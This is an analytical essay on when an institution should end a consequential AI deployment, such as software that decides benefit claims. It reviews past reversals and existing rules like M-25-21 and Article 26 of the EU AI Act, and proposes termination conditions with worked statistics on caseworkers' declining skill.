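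The police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg found it easier to stop using software that predicts where crimes will happen. They tested it for four years, commissioned an independent review and decided not to continue. They didn't need a scandal or a lawsuit to make them stop, because they had planned from the start to base that decision on evidence.

### Customer service jobs that came back

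Some companies have reversed their decisions much faster. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The finance workers' union challenged the decision, saying that calls were increasing and team leaders were having to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs.

Early in 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. More than a year later, in 2025, it began recruiting people again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna restored part of the human role but kept the assistant.

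These reversals were relatively easy. The bank's staff had not yet left, and Klarna could recruit from a large pool of experienced customer service workers. Customers also complain when they can't get help, so managers soon find out about poor service.

### What made a return possible

| Case | What ended or reversed it | Time in use | What made human work possible again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Managers wanted a single IT system | 7 years | The supplier's consultants, old records, training and a manager who still knew the work |
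| Robodebt | Legal action, after years of criticism | Nearly 5 years, including the pilot | The government could stop raising averaged debts without replacing them |
| Michigan fraud checks | Federal pressure and a lawsuit | 2 years | Staff resumed the checks, which state law later required |
| Baden-Württemberg policing | Independent review of a trial | 4 years | The software was still on trial |
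| Commonwealth Bank | Union challenge and rising demand | Weeks after announcing the cuts | The staff had not left |

None of these institutions withdrew a system because it had discovered that its staff were losing their skills. The accounting firm came closest to the situation that worries people who warn about drift, but it learned of the problem only after it had removed the software, and it might not have found out otherwise.

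The cases count against the idea that institutions can never go back. But the longest period of use in the table is seven years, and the accounting firm could still get help from outside. None of these institutions had to restart essential work after a whole generation of experts had retired.

Even a recovery as quick as the accounting firm's could leave the benefits office with a large backlog. After five years of drift, the office can handle only 12% of its claims without the software. If it switched the software off and took two years to climb steadily back to its original 85%, it would decide about 97,000 of the 200,000 claims that arrived in that time, leaving 103,000 families waiting. The queue would then keep growing until the office hired more caseworkers, because even at 85% it couldn't keep up with new claims.

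The office could avoid much of this backlog by taking back one type of claim at a time while the software handled the rest. But it would still be using a system it had decided to withdraw, which would be hard to defend if the software was wrongly refusing people the money they live on.

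## When a consequential deployment should be ended

The benefits office is less likely to get stuck halfway through a withdrawal if it decides, before buying the software, what would make it stop using it. A termination condition is a test set in advance. If the test is failed, the institution must end the deployment. Some public rules already require institutions to stop using an AI system, but they mostly deal with systems that malfunction or hurt people, and staff can forget how to do the job even while the software works well for years.

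### Existing duties to stop

The most direct of these rules binds US federal agencies. Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued it in the memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as M-25-21. The rule covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. AI that decides benefit claims is presumed to be high-impact, even if a person oversees the decisions.

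Agencies must test a high-impact system, assess its effects, monitor it, train and assess the staff who operate it, and arrange human oversight. They must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. If a use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

The duty has wide exceptions. It doesn't apply to intelligence agencies, national security systems or small, short pilots. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must recertify the waiver every year and publish a summary. And the memorandum's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules people wrote, so the duty wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt.

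Some agencies stopped using systems when the deadline passed. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs was operating 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The Department of Energy instead reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not published updates. FedScoop did not report any agency withdrawing a system because its staff had lost skills.

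Reclassification may become more common. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. Yet Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening.

The memorandum was still in use in September 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security cited it in a new policy. Later that month a presidential order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but they don't have to reissue older documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026).

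Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions. The organisation must also promptly tell the supplier and the authorities (European Commission, *Article 26*). After a serious incident, it must inform the supplier immediately (SpringLex, 2024).

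The article requires suspension rather than permanent withdrawal. For benefit decisions, the requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The third text, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, is advice. It asks organisations to have procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely". It also asks them to assign people to switch off systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use" (reproduced in Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*). The framework is voluntary (Winters and Fergusson, 2023, *Framing the Risk Management Framework*), so it needs no exceptions. NIST was revising it in March 2026 to remove references to misinformation,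 diversity and climate change, according to the blog post *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026) by RiskTemplate, which expected the practical parts to survive.

None of the three lists the loss of human capability as a reason to stop. M-25-21 comes closest, because an agency that stopped training and assessing its caseworkers would break the rules and have to discontinue the system. But if the agency assessed them and most did badly, a strict auditor could call their training insufficient, though there is no pass mark. The assessment also concerns whether staff can interpret the AI's output, which they might do adequately without being able to decide a claim alone.

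Under Article 26, a lawyer could argue that software becomes a risk to claimants' rights once its reviewers no longer catch its mistakes. The argument would work only if the software made enough serious mistakes. An office with very accurate software could therefore lose all its skill without being required to suspend the software.

### Five termination conditions

Yao proposes a capacity impact statement, and Wu and colleagues propose workflow records. These would supply some of what is missing, but neither would require anyone to end a deployment. The conditions below add that requirement. The last column shows how much of each condition is already in a rule. The repair periods are suggestions.

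| Condition for ending | Measure | Who sets the threshold | Time for repair | Who decides | Already in a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss too many errors and retraining fails | Planted errors, checked against natural ones | An independent inspector, before launch | 6 months | The inspector | No |
| Staff couldn't keep the work going for as long as it would take to restore it | Outage drills | The ministry, on the inspector's advice | 12 months, with no expansion of the system | The inspector | No |
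| People can't reach anyone able to explain and reverse a decision | Test claimants and a sample of real complaints | An ombudsman | 1 month | The ombudsman | Partly: M-25-21 requires human review and appeals, "when appropriate" |
| Nobody funds the maintenance work | Practice, tests and training delivered, compared with the plan | The body that approved the deployment | 3 months | Nobody, because approval lapses automatically | No |
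| The use is unlawful, or does more harm than good | Court rulings and legal advice, or a comparison with the best alternative | The law, or the ministry with published reasons | None if unlawful, otherwise 3 months | A court or regulator, or the inspector | Partly: M-25-21 and Article 26 cover serious risks |

The condition about restoring human work compares how long the office could run without the system before the queue of claims reached its limit with how long it would take to hire and train replacements. Suppose the ministry sets the limit at 25,000 claims, or three months' worth, and the office needs a year to hire and train replacements. About 8,333 claims arrive each month. In the office's first month, staff could handle 85% of them without the system, so the queue would grow by 1,250 a month and take 20 months to reach the limit. After five years of drift, they can handle only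 12%, so the queue would reach the limit in less than three and a half months, long before the new staff were ready.

To last the full year, the office must be able to handle at least 75% of its claims, assuming trainees decide none until they finish training. The office should estimate training time from its most recent recruits, because managers who want to keep the system have a reason to guess low.

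To test whether claimants can get help, an auditor can pose as someone whose claim the office has wrongly refused. The ombudsman might require her to reach a person who can explain and reverse the refusal within ten working days, in at least 95 of 100 attempts. Yao describes how this can fail when each person in a chain assumes that someone else still understands the work. The repair period is short because the office can usually fix the problem by giving a few experienced caseworkers a phone line and the power to change decisions. If it has no experienced caseworkers left, it will probably fail the first two tests as well.

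Cuts to funding for unaided practice are the earliest warning, since they usually come before caseworkers lose their skill. Under a 20% practice quota, caseworkers decide 5,000 claims unaided each quarter. If they decide fewer than 4,000, the office could get one more quarter to catch up before its approval to use the system lapses. The lapse would not require proof that claimants were harmed. A ministry that cut the funding could try to renew the approval anyway, so it would be better for a legislature to write the lapse into law.

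Unlawful use should end immediately, with no time allowed for repairs. Legal advice about a system must also go to someone outside the department that runs it, because Robodebt continued for years after officials received advice that it lacked a legal basis. Weighing harm against benefit is harder and requires comparing the system with a realistic alternative. M-25-21 helps by requiring agencies to document the effects of not using AI as well as the effects of using it.

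These conditions also depend on who can waive them. The Department of Homeland Security's new AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer and other designated officials require the retirement of uses that violate it. But the chief AI officer can also waive any of the policy's requirements, including bans, as long as the waiver is consistent with the law and government-wide policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", he said. The benefits office could require independent review, public notice and an expiry date for every waiver, and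 leave the decision to the inspector.

### When caseworkers catch 90 errors out of 200

Suppose another benefits office adopts these conditions. Before launch, its inspector decides that caseworkers must catch at least 60% of the errors she plants. At launch she plants 200 and they catch 150, or 75%. Two years later they catch 90 of 200, or 45%.

The 95% margin of error for the second test is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/200), or about 7 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 38% and 52%, compared with 69% to 81% at launch. If the caseworkers were still catching 60%, the chance of a result this low would be less than one in 10,000.

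That calculation treats every planted error as an independent trial, but one weak caseworker may miss all of hers. If 20 caseworkers each receive ten errors, and each caseworker's results are mildly correlated (0.1), the margin of error grows to about 9.5 points. The top of the range is 54.5%, so the office has still clearly failed.

If the system is wrong on 5% of 100,000 claims, its caseworkers now let through 2,750 of its errors a year, up from 1,250 at launch. The floor allows 2,000. If the decline was steady, they fell below the floor after about a year, so the inspector should have tested them more often. She and the office then take these steps:

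1. Within two weeks, the inspector checks that the planted errors were no harder than those used at launch. She also checks whether caseworkers miss as many natural errors in a random sample of claims.
2. The office immediately gives every recommended refusal to a second caseworker. If two people each catch 45% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.55², or about 70%. The real figure will be lower, because they will tend to miss the same ones.
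3. The office tests its caseworkers without the software and reads its logs to find out whether they have lost skill, stopped paying attention or come to trust the system too much. It has six months to fix the cause, which may mean smaller caseloads as well as retraining.
4. Experienced staff recheck a sample of the refusals made since the launch test. If many are wrong, they recheck the rest.
5. The inspector plants 200 new errors. If the caseworkers fail again, the office must end the deployment, unless the ministry makes a fresh case for letting the software decide.

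If the pass mark for the retest is 120 out of 200, caseworkers who really catch 55% of errors have about a 9% chance of passing by luck, and a 24% chance if they get three attempts. The office should therefore get only one attempt.

The inspector could also require the team to catch at least 134 of the planted errors, the lowest score whose margin of error lies entirely above 60%. A team that had recovered to its launch standard would almost certainly pass, but a team whose true catch rate was 65% would fail about 70% of the time. Planting more errors would reduce the chance of wrongly passing or failing a team, but would take more of the caseworkers' time.

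### Suspend, restrict, end or convert

After a failed test, an office can suspend the deployment instead of ending it, switching the system off until it has fixed a specific problem. This suits a sudden fault, such as a bad software update, because the office can fix it in weeks. It doesn't suit a slow loss of skill unless staff can handle the full workload in the meantime. A suspension also needs an end date, or the office may quietly turn the system back on when the queue grows.

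Restricting the system means keeping it for only some of the work. Wu and colleagues help to choose which work by asking whether a qualified person can see that the output is wrong, whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and how much is at stake. The office might let the system go on recommending awards but send every claim it would refuse to an experienced caseworker, who starts from scratch, because a wrong refusal can make a family lose its home, while a wrong award wastes public money. If the system would refuse 30,000 claims a year and each took an hour to review, the office would need about 20 caseworkers who can decide a claim unaided.

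If the office ends the deployment, people take over all the work permanently. The office then has to keep the old records, tell claimants how to challenge past decisions, and make sure no one brings the same tool back under another name.

The ministry can also openly let the software replace caseworkers' judgment, by announcing that the software now decides and giving a new justification. It can't rely on the old approval, which rested on the promise that caseworkers would decide. It would need a law that permits automated decisions, published tests of the system working alone, and enough skilled people to hear appeals and check a regular sample of its decisions. Yao argues that an institution that removes an opportunity for practice should be able to say whether anything of value was lost as a result.

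On accuracy alone, conversion would be a mistake in this example. The system alone would make 5,000 wrong decisions a year. Even though the caseworkers failed the test, they and the system together would make about 3,700, assuming the caseworkers also overturn 1% of its correct recommendations. If the system erred on only 1% of claims, it would make 1,000 wrong decisions alone and about 1,540 with the caseworkers, and the ministry would have a much better case for conversion.

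Managers could abuse this option by letting caseworkers' skills decline and then pointing out that only the software can do the job. To prevent that, the ministry should compare the software's performance with that of the caseworkers at launch, and keep the software restricted until the ministry has decided.

### If stopping hurts the people the system serves

The failing office makes about 3,700 mistakes a year with its software. Practised caseworkers would make 8,000 without AI, and the office's own caseworkers may be out of practice. Ending the deployment could therefore more than double the number of people who receive a wrong decision, and many claimants would also wait longer. An objector can reasonably ask why claimants should suffer because the office failed to train its staff.

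This is a good argument against switching a useful system off overnight, which is why the first four conditions allow time for repair. M-25-21 similarly lets a chief AI officer waive a requirement that would increase overall risks to safety or rights. The inspector could also postpone the end of a deployment if stopping it would do more harm than continuing, as long as she published her reasons and set a date for the postponement to expire.

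But the lost skill matters more than the current number of mistakes shows. Suppose an update doubles the system's error rate to 10%. Caseworkers at the launch standard would let 2,500 of its errors through each year, while those who catch only 45% would let through 5,500. Keeping caseworkers skilled partly protects against faults nobody has seen yet. Claimants also lose something when nobody can explain a refusal.

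In some cases, ending a deployment would do more harm than continuing it, even after every attempt at repair has failed. A hospital with too few radiologists might miss more tumours without its AI than with it, even if its staff now check the results poorly. The hospital could then justify relying on the system, provided it did so openly and did not tell patients that a doctor had checked their scans.

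### Getting out while it is still possible

The other objection is that drift makes a system hardest to withdraw when withdrawal is most needed. The heavy caseloads and lack of practice that keep caseworkers from catching errors also keep them from working without the system. By the time the planted-error test shows a serious problem, the office may have nobody who can take over. Yao observes that the harm from lost capacity usually becomes apparent only when someone has to explain, repair or refuse the system. The accounting firm discovered what its program had been doing only after removing it.

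This objection is right about thresholds that an office reaches late, which is a reason to set them early. In the office that drifted for five years, the share of claims that staff could handle alone fell from 85% to 12%. If the share fell steadily, it lost 14.6 percentage points a year, and after about eight months it would have been below the 75% the office needed.

The office also needs time to notice and respond. If it runs a drill every quarter and takes another quarter to act, it could lose about 7 more points over a delay of up to six months, so it should start repairs at about 82%, only 3 points below where it began. With drills twice a year, it could lose 11 points and would have to start repairs at 86%, above its level on the first day. An office with so little to spare needs more frequent drills or more trained staff before it installs the system.

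Rehearsing the withdrawal gives staff practice and makes these numbers more trustworthy, because the office finds out how many claims people can decide without the system and which records they can't open. Suppose the office works without the system for one week in each quarter, and an unaided claim takes 15 minutes longer. With about 1,920 claims a week, the four weeks add roughly 1,920 hours a year, or 1.3 full-time posts. Staff can compare their decisions with the system's afterwards, as with practice claims.

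The supplier's contract can also make leaving harder. Vought advises federal agencies to seek terms that prevent dependence on one supplier and to keep sufficient rights to their own data. The benefits office would need its case files and log of past corrections in a form readable without the supplier's software. Its staff should open them during the drill.

An office that has already drifted into relying on the system can't set its thresholds early. It has to stop expanding the system, recruit trainees while it still has someone to teach them, and take back one type of claim at a time as the trainees qualify.
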